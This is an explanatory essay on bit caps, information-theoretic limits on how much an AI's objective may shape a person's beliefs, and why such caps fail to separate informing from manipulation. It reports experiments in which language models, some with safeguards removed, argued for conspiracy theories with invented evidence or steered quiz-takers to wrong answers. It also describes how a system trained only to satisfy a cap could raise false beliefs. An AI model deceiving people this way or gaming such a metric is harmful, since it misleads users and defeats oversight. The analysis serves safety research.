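# Why bits of influence cannot by themselves separate informing from manipulating

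## What does it mean to bound an AI's influence on beliefs in bits?

A bit cap is a proposed guarantee against manipulation by artificial intelligence. It limits, in bits, how much a person's beliefs may depend on an AI system's objective. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers similarly limit how much a program's public output may depend on a secret. The rationale is that an AI cannot be steering a person toward its objective if the person would end up believing much the same things whatever that objective was.

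### Manipulation and persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives the usual distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. Manipulation means influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion means using honest, rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. The report calls this distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

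*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behavior makes sense as the result of planning how the influence will serve an objective, though the paper states that this implies nothing about machine minds. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One account of harm it cites is counterfactual, meaning that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

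Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to measure. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or behave manipulatively without one. Tests for intent tend to require knowing the system's model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Asking people whether a system changed them covertly may itself prompt them to answer yes. Measuring harm requires a baseline, and choosing one is a value judgment, since people's views change anyway and many of those changes are good for them.

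For a limit on influence over beliefs, rougher definitions are enough. Informing is changing a belief by giving the person good evidence for the change. Manipulating is changing it by means that don't depend on good evidence, or that misuse it. The definition includes misuse because people can also manipulate with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a flight.

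### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x) is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes on average. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports it correctly nine times out of ten. The uncertainty, or entropy, is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, the same as for a 90/10 coin, so the report carries 0.53 bits. A report from a friend who lies nine times out of ten also carries 0.53 bits, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether a report is true. Mutual information is symmetric, is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, and can never exceed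 the entropy of either one.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the average mutual information between X and Y once Z is known. If X and Z are the results of tossing two fair coins, and Y records whether they match, knowing X alone doesn't help predict Y, so I(X;Y) = 0. Once Z is known, X determines Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Conditioning can also reduce mutual information. If X and Y are both copies of the coin toss Z, I(X;Y) is 1 bit, but I(X;Y|Z) is 0.

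### Leakage and noninterference

Security researchers divide a program's inputs into secret ("high") and public ("low") ones and ask what an observer could learn about the secret inputs from the output. In the standard model, described in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025), the program is a channel from a secret to an observable output, the observer updates by Bayes' rule, and leakage is the change in what the observer knows. If we measure knowledge by entropy and average over outputs, leakage is the mutual information between the secret and the output. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) defines "average information leakage" this way.

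The average number of bits a program leaks can differ from the change in an observer's uncertainty on any single run. In an example that Soares and colleagues discuss, a secret has three possible values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the program outputs *a* for the likely value and *b* for either of the others. The observer starts with 0.67 bits of uncertainty. Output *a* removes all of it, while output *b* rules out the most likely value but leaves two equally likely ones, which raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. Averaged over all runs, the program leaks 0.54 bits.

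Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires zero leakage. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives a two-line program that violates it: if the secret h is 0, set the public variable l to 1, and otherwise set l to 0. No single run can show the violation. A run that ends with l = 1, for example, could also come from a program that always sets l to 1. The leak appears only when that run is compared with another that has a different secret. This is why the definition in *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) compares pairs: any two runs with the same public inputs, whatever their secrets, must have the same public outputs. The public inputs have to match because a difference in them could also change the outputs. As *Hypercontracts* (2021) points out, one pair of runs that breaks the rule is enough to refute noninterference.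 For programs that use randomness, *HyperPCTL* (2018) requires the probabilities of the outputs to be equal, rather than the outputs themselves.

Many useful programs have to fail this test. A password checker, for example, must reveal whether the password was right. Clarkson and colleagues describe two ways to relax the rule. One allows a specified fact to leak, and the other allows a limited amount of leakage about anything. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any value, a limit of n bits means at most 2ⁿ distinguishable outputs for a given public input, so a checker that answers only "right" or "wrong" stays within 1 bit. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) uses the same count. The bit cap comes directly from this limit on the amount of leakage.

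### From secrets to objectives

The idea carries over to an AI adviser if the AI's objective, G, replaces the secret and the person's later belief, B, replaces the public output. For a yes-or-no question, B is the probability the person gives to "yes" after hearing from the AI. The runs to compare are conversations with the same person about the same question, in which only the AI's objective differs. Noninterference now requires that changing the objective does not change B. A bit cap relaxes this by letting the objective make a limited difference.

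Bounding the AI's messages instead would be stricter than necessary, because processing an output cannot increase the information it leaks, and a belief is partly a processed message. Two objectives might produce quite different wording and still leave the person with the same beliefs. Experimenters also already measure beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tracks changes in belief and behavior, and compares people who talked to an AI with people who read static flip cards. Belief is not the only outcome worth protecting, though. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on warning users about manipulation during a chat, separates limiting belief change from several other aims, such as recalibrating trust and helping the user leave the conversation.

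In security, a secret needs protection from an observer, whereas here the observer is the person who needs protection from the AI's objective. Security researchers use the term "contamination" for untrusted inputs corrupting trusted outputs. The arithmetic is the same in both directions because mutual information is symmetric.

A bit cap compares the AI under one objective with the same AI under another, so nobody has to work out what the person would have believed unaided. Older and neighboring proposals do need an account of the world without the AI. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider requiring that the likely future be the same whether or not anyone turned the AI on. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) measures an adviser's power by how far it can move events from the course the person would have taken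 alone.

It does need a list of possible objectives and, in its simpler form, a probability for each. These might come from a developer's uncertainty about what training has produced, or from a tester who assigns objectives by tossing a coin. The probabilities limit how large I(G;B) can be. If the tester gives one objective a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy of G is about 0.08 bits, so I(G;B) cannot exceed that, however badly the AI behaves under the unlikely objective.

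### An average cap and a worst-case cap

The average form of the guarantee is

I(G;B) ≤ b.

Learning the person's final belief would reduce uncertainty about the AI's objective by at most b bits on average. If one of two equally likely objectives always led the person to believe yes and the other always no, the belief would reveal the objective, and I(G;B) would be 1 bit.

The worst-case form follows differential privacy, a standard promise in data publishing that a release will hardly depend on any one person's record. For every two objectives g and g′, and every set S of possible beliefs,

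Pr(B in S | G = g) ≤ e^ε · Pr(B in S | G = g′) + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a belief that arises in 20% of conversations under one objective can arise in at most about 22% under any other. The limit does not depend on how probable each objective is, so the trick with the 99% prior does not work. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) connects such guarantees directly to beliefs. It treats a data release as a move in a game that shifts a receiver's beliefs, and recovers differential privacy with δ = 0 as a special case. However, the receiver's beliefs are about the secret data, whereas B is a belief about the world.

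The bound depends on the condition holding for "every two objectives." Ordinary differential privacy compares only neighboring databases, which differ in one entry, and du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that for any ε, this guarantee can still allow arbitrarily many bits to leak. The right model is local differential privacy, which *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) states for any pair of secret values.

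When δ = 0, the worst-case cap implies an average cap with b = ε/ln 2. The proof is short if the possible beliefs form a finite list:

1. Take any belief β and any objective g. The guarantee gives Pr(β|g) ≤ e^ε · Pr(β|g′) for every g′.
2. The overall probability Pr(β) is a weighted average of the values Pr(β|g′). Averaging the inequality over g′ therefore gives Pr(β|g) ≤ e^ε · Pr(β).
3. So log₂ [Pr(β|g)/Pr(β)] is at most log₂ e^ε, which equals ε/ln 2.
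4. I(G;B) is the average of exactly that logarithm over objectives and beliefs, and an average cannot exceed the largest value it averages.

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz reach the same figure from a bound on how far an output can move the observer's probability for each secret. By Bayes' rule that is the same ratio as in step 2. In numbers, ε = 0.1 guarantees at most 0.14 bits, and ε = 1 at most 1.44.

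The conversion never understates the leakage, but it can overstate it considerably. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be yes or no, and a system reports it correctly with probability 2/3 and flips it otherwise. Each report is at most twice as likely under one answer as under the other, so ε = ln 2 and the conversion gives an upper limit of 1 bit. The actual leakage is 0.08 bits. The gap is proportionally larger for small ε. *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of $E_\gamma$-Divergence* (2021) cites a bound that, for two equally likely inputs, is ε²/8 nats, or about 0.002 bits at ε = 0.1.

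*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that there is no conversion in the other direction, from a cap on average bits to a bound on ε. Suppose that under one of two equally likely objectives, one conversation in a thousand leaves the person certain of a falsehood, and that every other conversation, under either objective, leaves the person with the same belief. I(G;B) is then about 0.0005 bits, which would pass almost any average cap. With δ = 0, no ε is large enough, because the false certainty never occurs under the other objective. With δ = 0.001, the system passes even when ε = 0.

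So δ cannot be ignored, because an AI that reveals its objective with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing about it, leaks δ·H(G) bits, which grows with the number of possible objectives. The problem is worse for databases, where the guarantee compares only neighboring databases. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that in this setting even an exponentially small δ removes any useful limit on mutual information.

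### The appeal of a cap

Neither form of the cap needs a judge of truth, which is an advantage over the alternatives. Developers who train a model to give true answers must first define truth, which Bengio and colleagues call a thorny concept, and the training can end up rewarding subtler deception. Monitoring for manipulative outputs requires a definition of manipulation, which is also hard to give. With a bit cap, testers can detect a difference between two conversations without inferring whether the system planned it or asking the person whether they noticed anything. They need to vary the AI's objective and record the person's belief. Varying the objective is a well-defined task, though it may be difficult when the AI's real objective is unknown.

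The cap requires so little because it limits the amount of influence without distinguishing between kinds. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar, conservative position that treats all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. They object that many systems are valuable because they influence people. Software that orders a student's math exercises is meant to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't.

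## Why does a bit cap also penalize true and helpful communication?

A person's belief can depend on two things about an AI adviser: the evidence it has, E, and its objective, G. Their joint influence on the belief is the sum of two parts:

I(E,G;B) = I(E;B) + I(G;B|E).

This identity is the chain rule for mutual information, and it comes from removing uncertainty in two steps. Someone who knows nothing about the conversation has H(B) bits of uncertainty about what the person ended up believing. On average, learning the evidence removes I(E;B) of those bits, and then learning the objective removes another I(G;B|E).

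The first term measures how closely the person's belief tracks the facts, so a good informant makes it as large as possible. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the belief always matches the answer. The second term measures how much the belief still depends on the objective once the facts are fixed. Neither term can be negative, so a cap on their sum also limits how much the informant can inform the person.

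Suppose the cap on the total is 0.1 bits. A friend who tried to guess the right answer from the person's belief alone would then succeed at most 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This limit applies even to an AI whose only possible objective is to report the truth. Its second term is zero, but informing alone can reach the cap. More detailed questions need more bits. Telling a patient which of eight equally likely conditions they have takes 3 bits, thirty times the cap.

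So nobody who wants a useful adviser should cap the total. The bit cap instead limits I(G;B), a narrower quantity that can never exceed the total. An AI with a single fixed objective has I(G;B) = 0 however much it teaches people, but a guarantee about one objective would be empty, since the point of the cap is to compare several. Once there are two objectives, informing people can count against the AI again.

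### One question and five pairs of objectives

Suppose the only question is whether the tap water is safe to drink today. Yes and no are equally likely, and the AI knows the answer. The person has no other source and takes the AI at its word, so B is 1 if the AI says yes, 0 if it says no, and 0.5 if it says nothing. The AI has one of two equally likely objectives. Here are five possible pairs of objectives.

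- **Report or silent.** The AI either reports the true answer or says nothing.
- **Push yes or push no.** The AI either makes the person believe the water is safe or makes them believe it is unsafe, whatever the truth.
- **Report or invert.** The AI either reports the true answer or reports its opposite.
- **Instructed by the facts.** A health office has tested the water. It tells the AI to warn residents if the water is unsafe and to reassure them if it is safe, so the AI always speaks truly.
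- **Same push.** The AI wants either to protect the water company's reputation or to keep the town calm. Both objectives lead it to say that the water is safe, whatever the truth.

In every pair except "instructed by the facts," a coin toss decides the AI's objective, so the objective carries no information about the water. I(G;B) measures how much the person's final belief reveals about that objective to someone who hasn't seen the water test.

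| Pair | How often the person ends up believing something false | I(G;B) |
|---|---|---|
| Report or silent | Never | 1 bit |
| Push yes or push no | Half the time | 1 bit |
| Report or invert | Half the time | 0 |
| Instructed by the facts | Never | 1 bit |
| Same push | Half the time | 0 |

In the report-or-silent pair, a belief of 0 or 1 means that the AI was reporting and a belief of 0.5 means that it was silent, so the belief reveals the objective completely, which is 1 bit of information. In the push-yes-or-push-no pair, the belief also reveals the objective, because it matches the answer the AI was pushing. The same is true of the AI that the health office instructs, since residents believe the water is unsafe exactly when the AI's objective was to warn them.

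The report-or-invert pair scores zero because the answer is yes half the time. Whether an AI reports the truth or the opposite, the person ends up believing yes in half of conversations and no in the other half, so someone who doesn't know the answer cannot tell the two AIs apart. The same-push pair scores zero because the person believes yes every time.

The two pairs that produce no false beliefs score 1 bit, the highest possible score for two objectives. Of the three pairs in which half of the beliefs are false, report-or-invert and same-push score 0 bits. Any cap below 1 bit therefore rejects both honest pairs and accepts two of the misleading ones. Push-yes-or-push-no is the only one of the five pairs for which the cap gives the result its supporters would want. Switching to the worst-case form doesn't help, because report-or-invert and same-push satisfy it even with ε = 0 and δ = 0,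 since each belief is equally likely under both objectives.

These cases are invented, so they don't measure how often an honest AI would fail a real test. They do show that a high score doesn't prove manipulation and a low score doesn't prove honesty.

### What a cap costs an honest AI

An honest AI could still meet a cap by answering less often. Take the report-or-silent pair again, and suppose that under the reporting objective the AI now answers only a fraction q of questions, staying silent on the rest. A belief of 0 or 1 still reveals that it has the reporting objective. A belief of 0.5 has become ambiguous, and leaves a probability of (1 − q)/(2 − q) that the AI is a reporter who happened to keep quiet. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p,

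I(G;B) = 1 − (1 − q/2) · h((1 − q)/(2 − q)).

Setting this equal to the cap gives the largest q the AI is allowed. The reporting AI may answer about 2% of the time under a cap of 0.01 bits, 19% under 0.1 bits, and 71% under 0.5 bits.

Hedging doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the AI answers every question, but so tentatively that the person's belief moves only from 50% to 51% or 49%. I(G;B) is still a full bit, because a belief of 51% never occurs when the AI is silent. With real people, whose beliefs vary and whose survey answers are noisy, such a small shift would probably be too hard to detect. So hedging might pass a practical test, but only to the extent that it fails to inform people.

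The worst-case cap is harsher. It requires the probability of any set of beliefs under one objective to be at most e^ε times its probability under another, plus δ. A silent AI never produces either of the certain beliefs, 0 and 1, so the set containing both has probability zero under silence, and multiplying that by e^ε still gives zero. The reporting AI may therefore answer with probability at most δ, however large ε is. If δ is one in a thousand, it can answer at most one question in a thousand on average.

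An easier but worse way to satisfy the cap is to leave the reporting AI unchanged and have the silent one answer at random. Both AIs then leave the person believing yes half the time and no half the time, so I(G;B) falls from 1 bit to 0 and the worst-case cap is satisfied too. But the person now has a false belief in a quarter of all conversations, up from none. A developer who trained a system to satisfy the cap and checked nothing else could get this result.

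All of these figures depend on the choice of objectives to compare. Keep the AI that always reports the truth and change only its partner:

- Against silence, I(G;B) is 1 bit.
- Against an AI that always pushes yes, it is 0.31 bits.
- Against an AI that inverts the answer, it is 0.
- Against an AI that has some other objective but also reports the truth, it is 0.

The reporting AI does the same thing in all four comparisons, so the 19% limit reflects the pair being compared and little about the reporter. The cap's supporters could reasonably reply that silence should be left off the list of objectives. If every objective on the list involved telling people the truth about the water, and the objectives differed only in, say, which brand of kettle the AI would like to sell, the cap would not limit what the AI could tell people about the water.

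The reply works only if someone can justify leaving silence off the list. Flawed training could realistically produce an AI that withholds what it knows, so a developer who is unsure what a system is trying to do can't rule silence out. Dropping it because it makes a truthful AI look bad means deciding in advance which differences in belief are acceptable, and the cap was attractive because it seemed to avoid that decision. Dropping silence also wouldn't help the AI that the health office instructs, because both of its objectives involve telling the truth. The difference in belief there comes entirely from the state of the water, which is why the objective's influence should be measured with the evidence held fixed.

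### True beliefs and their opposites

The trouble has a general cause. Mutual information is

I(G;B) = Σ p(g,b) log₂ [p(g,b) / (p(g)p(b))],

where the sum runs over every combination of an objective g and a belief b. Only probabilities enter the formula. The beliefs themselves serve as labels, to keep one outcome apart from another, so giving each belief a different label changes nothing as long as no two beliefs end up sharing one. Mathematicians describe this by saying that mutual information is invariant under one-to-one relabelling.

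One such relabelling replaces B with 1 − B, so everyone who was certain that the water was safe is now certain that it is unsafe, and vice versa. This changes neither I(G;B) nor I(E;B), the term that a good informant maximizes. An AI that always lies about the water therefore has the same I(E;B), 1 bit, as an AI that always tells the truth about it. The friend who usually lied about the coin toss was a milder case.

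This makes sense in communications engineering, where a receiver who knows that a channel flips every digit can flip them back and lose nothing. The person asking about the water can't do this, because they believe what the AI tells them and don't know there is anything to flip back.

Relabelling also explains why hedging failed. Replacing "certain" with "51% sure" throughout is a one-to-one change, so it leaves the number of bits the same. Bits depend on whether two objectives lead to different beliefs, not on how far apart those beliefs are, so shifting someone's belief by one percentage point can score the same as convincing them completely.

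Scores that compare a belief with the truth don't have this defect. A common one is the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the right answer. In base 2, it is 0 for someone who heard the truth, −1 for someone who heard nothing, and minus infinity for someone whom the AI convinced of the opposite. But a tester has to know the right answer to compute this score, whereas the cap's main advantage was that it didn't require anyone to judge what is true. The right answer is easy to establish for tap water but hard for most of the questions on which people worry about manipulation.

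### Kulveit, Harms and Byrnes

Several AI safety writers have run into versions of this problem, mostly while trying to define corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

The proposal mathematically closest to a bit cap has a different purpose. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, challenged readers of the forum LessWrong to list design principles for a limited AI that could do one job without destroying the world. The first of Jan Kulveit's fifteen suggestions in reply was to penalize an AI for acquiring resources, for example by measuring the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of its environment. If the state of a remote asteroid becomes easy to predict from the state of the AI, the AI may well have done something to the asteroid.

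Kulveit's penalty does not concern human beliefs, though it is sometimes remembered as a limit on influence in general. An AI asked to book a flight has no reason to alter asteroids, so suppressing all of its influence on them does the user little harm. But influence on the user's beliefs is often the service the user asked for. The measure has a known flaw even with asteroids, because mutual information is symmetric. An AI that had only studied an asteroid through a telescope would also share information with it, and would be penalized.

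The same conflict appears in another reply in the thread, whose writer wanted an AI to avoid affecting or optimizing the user but also to explain its failures as loudly and in as much detail as possible. The writer added that keeping persuasion-optimized information away from users was "very incompatible" with some of the other principles on the list, and suggested choosing problems where such information was unlikely to come up.

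In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to write a formula for corrigibility that rewards an AI for empowering a person but not for changing what the person values. The formula multiplies a measure of empowerment by a measure of similarity, which compares the values the person would likely have after the AI acts with those they would likely have if it did nothing. Similarity is 1 if the AI makes no difference to those values and falls toward 0 as the difference grows.

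This is the report-or-silent comparison applied to values instead of beliefs. Harms immediately called the measure a bad choice, adopted for lack of a better one, because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, such as by talking with them about the history of philosophy. The formula might even favor brainwashing people to undo whatever they had learned from the AI. Harms later disowned the whole formula, but because of a separate error in how it measured power.

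Readers also pointed out that if the person's values have to stay close to what they would have been without the AI, the AI can't protect the person from anyone else's manipulation, since that manipulation would have succeeded without the AI. Harms agreed, and suggested comparing the AI with a version of itself that freezes for only a minute or so. That helps with outside manipulators, because the comparison no longer includes everything they would have done over the years. But a philosophy lesson would still be penalized, because a minute of explanation can change someone's mind.

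One reader proposed giving each instruction an approved amount of influence, much like a bit cap. "Teach me about philosophy" would allow only the ordinary influence of a philosophy lesson. Harms liked the idea but imagined a propagandist who rewards AIs for instilling certain values in their users. An AI could then use its approved influence to please the propagandist instead of to teach. The objection applies equally to a bit cap, because it limits how much influence the AI has but not what the AI uses it for.

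Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, thought that Harms had understated the problem. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published on May 11, 2026, Byrnes argued that even plain facts can change what a person wants, so a penalty on changing people's goals would also penalize telling them things. Byrnes made the same complaint about proposals to minimize an AI's impact on the world, since good counsel and bad manipulation both affect people's goals and can both have large effects.

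Harms replied in the comments by distinguishing terminal values, which are what a person ultimately cares about, from the plans they make to serve them. Under Harms's rule, an AI could tell someone that a store was closed, which would change their plan to go there but not their values. It shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs. Byrnes added a note that the original claim might be an overstatement, but still saw no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of brain-like AI that Byrnes studies.

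Harms's distinction seems sound as a defense of a penalty on changing values, but it doesn't defend a cap on beliefs. Harms offered "The store is closed" as an obviously harmless example, but an AI that reports this produces a different belief from an AI that stays silent, so this report-or-silent pair scores the full bit.

Byrnes's account of teaching poses a more direct threat to the cap. Byrnes considers an AI that supplies relevant information but doesn't care what the person concludes from it. This fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well, and Byrnes grants that it has a lot going for it. But Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover true and surprising things and explain them, and doubts that anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer optimizes for a change in the listener's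 beliefs by noticing where the listener is confused, thinking about how to set them straight, and trying again. Harms had made the related point that AIs indifferent to what people decide would not go out of their way to bring people the information they need.

A teacher who wants the pupil to understand will leave the pupil with different beliefs from a teacher who is only filling the hour. The better the first one teaches, the easier it is to tell from the pupil's beliefs which teacher they had, so the cap restricts teaching most when it is most effective. Byrnes's claim that good explanation requires wanting the pupil to understand is a judgment about how minds work, and it may not hold for every AI. The problem with the cap doesn't depend on that claim, because in the report-or-silent pair the AI only needs to answer a question.

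Commenters on the essay looked for a way to allow teaching while ruling out manipulation. One suggested that an AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming at what they conclude. If a person understood an argument and still rejected it out of prejudice, the AI would not press further. This distinction doesn't apply to the water question, where understanding the evidence and knowing the answer are the same thing, but it has some appeal for complicated questions. Another commenter pointed out that Byrnes's ideal explainer closely resembles a sincere conspiracy theorist, who also notices where people are "confused" and works tirelessly to correct them. The two differ in whether what they teach is true, and relabelling removes that difference from a count of bits.

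A third commenter proposed looking at the listener instead of the AI's objective. A manipulator who wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt the argument to each person, and everyone will end up choosing them. A counselor's conversations end differently for different people, because people want different things. This test is promising for choices but poor for beliefs about facts, since a good chemist and a paid liar may each get a whole town to agree about its water.

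## Do experiments find equal influence from AI that informs and AI that misleads?

AI that informs and AI that misleads have about equal influence when people start out unsure of the answer, but the truth does better when they are already confident of it. The largest test with unsure people is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking").

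### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, assigned the model a side at random, and asked for the rating again after the conversation.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ statistically significantly. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it,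 again with no significant difference in size.

This design is close to what a bit cap would require a tester to do. The assigned side is the model's objective, G, and the final rating is the belief, B. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, how much the final rating depends on the side directly estimates I(G;B). The experiment is the push-yes-or-push-no pair with real people, except that the right answer is nearly always no. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true, so debunking usually left people closer to the truth and bunking usually left them further from it. But I(G;B) is one number for the two groups together, so Costello and colleagues had to check the theories to tell which group the model misled.

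The experiments measured influence in points on a scale, not in bits. An exact conversion requires the full distribution of ratings in each group, but a rough estimate is possible. The two groups in Study 1 ended up 25.7 points apart. If the ratings in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, I(G;B) would be about 0.17 bits. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 0.39 bits. Either figure would exceed a cap of 0.1 bits, and the debunking would have contributed about as much to the excess as the bunking.

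Although the averages were equal, 16% of the debunking group in Study 1 moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of the bunking group. This might mean that the truth is more likely to change someone's mind completely. Part of the difference may also come from the scale, since nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points, and the average participant started at 55.

Corrections worked well, at least immediately. After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversations. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to know that a correction was needed.

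Participants gave little sign of knowing when a model was misleading them. In Studies 1 and 2, they rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than the debunking model's, and the two models as about equally unbiased. They had picked theories they half believed, so the bunking model may have seemed friendlier because it agreed with them. This preference is less certain than the effects on belief, because a combined rating slightly favored the debunking model when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and excluded conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions.

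### Adding an instruction to be truthful

In Study 3 the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.55. An automated fact-checker scored the claims supporting the model's side from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the last column shows how many scored below 40.

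| Study | Model's side | Change in belief (points) | Average accuracy | Clearly false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards | For | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| 1: no safeguards | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| 2: ordinary model | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| 2: ordinary model | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| 3: told to be truthful | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| 3: told to be truthful | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

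The instruction restricted what the model said but not how far belief could move. It had little effect on debunking, where most of the claims were already accurate. It weakened bunking in two ways. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it introduced accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was about two-thirds as large as in Study 2, so accurate facts could still mislead people. Study 3 recruited its own participants and the researchers label its results exploratory, so comparing it with Study 2 gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

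The instruction also made belief depend less on which side the model argued. The gap between the groups shrank from 24.8 points in Study 2 to 15.5 in Study 3, which would count as an improvement under a bit cap. But the gap would also have been 15.5 points if the model had still raised belief by 11.9 points when bunking and lowered it by only 3.6 when debunking. If the spread of ratings were the same too, the number of bits would be equal, and a developer who only had to satisfy the cap would have no reason to prefer the actual result.

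Study 4 tested four newer models with their usual safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when bunking and lowered it by 17 to 25 when debunking. GPT-5.2 followed the bunking instruction in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points even in its bunking group. Because it lowered belief under both instructions, its I(G;B) would probably be low. A model that promoted conspiracy theories under both instructions could score just as low, as in the same-push pair.

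The size of the effect also did not increase with the share of false claims. False claims made up 41% of Claude's case for the theories, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude still raised belief the most, although the differences among the three were fairly small.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and checked 466,769 of the models' claims about political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. The same instruction often made the models less accurate, and the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate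 claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate.

Evidence, real or apparent, also seems to matter for debunking. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that debunking became much less effective when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Halving the length of the AI's responses made no clear difference.

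### Questions with an answer key

Almost all the conspiracy theories were false, so arguing against one usually meant telling the truth about it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) separated persuasion from truth-telling by using quiz questions. It paid people for correct answers to two-option questions and, on each question, randomly assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet to try to steer them to the right answer or the wrong one.

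People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised this to 82.4%, and deceptive persuasion lowered it to 55.1%, so the two effects were about equal in size. Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive. The gap between these rates overstates the advantage of truthful persuasion, because most participants would have chosen the right answer anyway.

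Claude's two objectives here are a noisy version of the report-or-invert pair. If the first option is right on half the questions, I(G;B) is again zero, although accuracy differs by 27 percentage points between the two objectives. Scoring the answers with an answer key reveals the difference, but each scored answer still carries only about 0.06 bits about Claude's objective, which is below a cap of 0.1 bits. Participants' confidence ratings might add a little more information.

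True answers had a clearer advantage among confident people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for right or wrong answers to questions mostly about physics, probability and logic. In an exploratory analysis of conversations where the model disagreed with the participant, people who had been 50% confident, on a scale where 0 is a pure guess, were persuaded about as often by false answers as by true ones. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because confident people who were right became harder to persuade that they were wrong. The advantage disappeared when the model gave only an answer, with no conversation.

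Without feedback, people also failed to learn which model to trust. In one experiment, a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants on a fifth question, while a model that had argued for the right answer each time persuaded 90%. When participants in a similar experiment saw the right answer after every conversation, the first model persuaded 61% and the second 95%. Jones and colleagues chose fifth questions that these participants had been least sure about, which helps explain why all four figures are so high.

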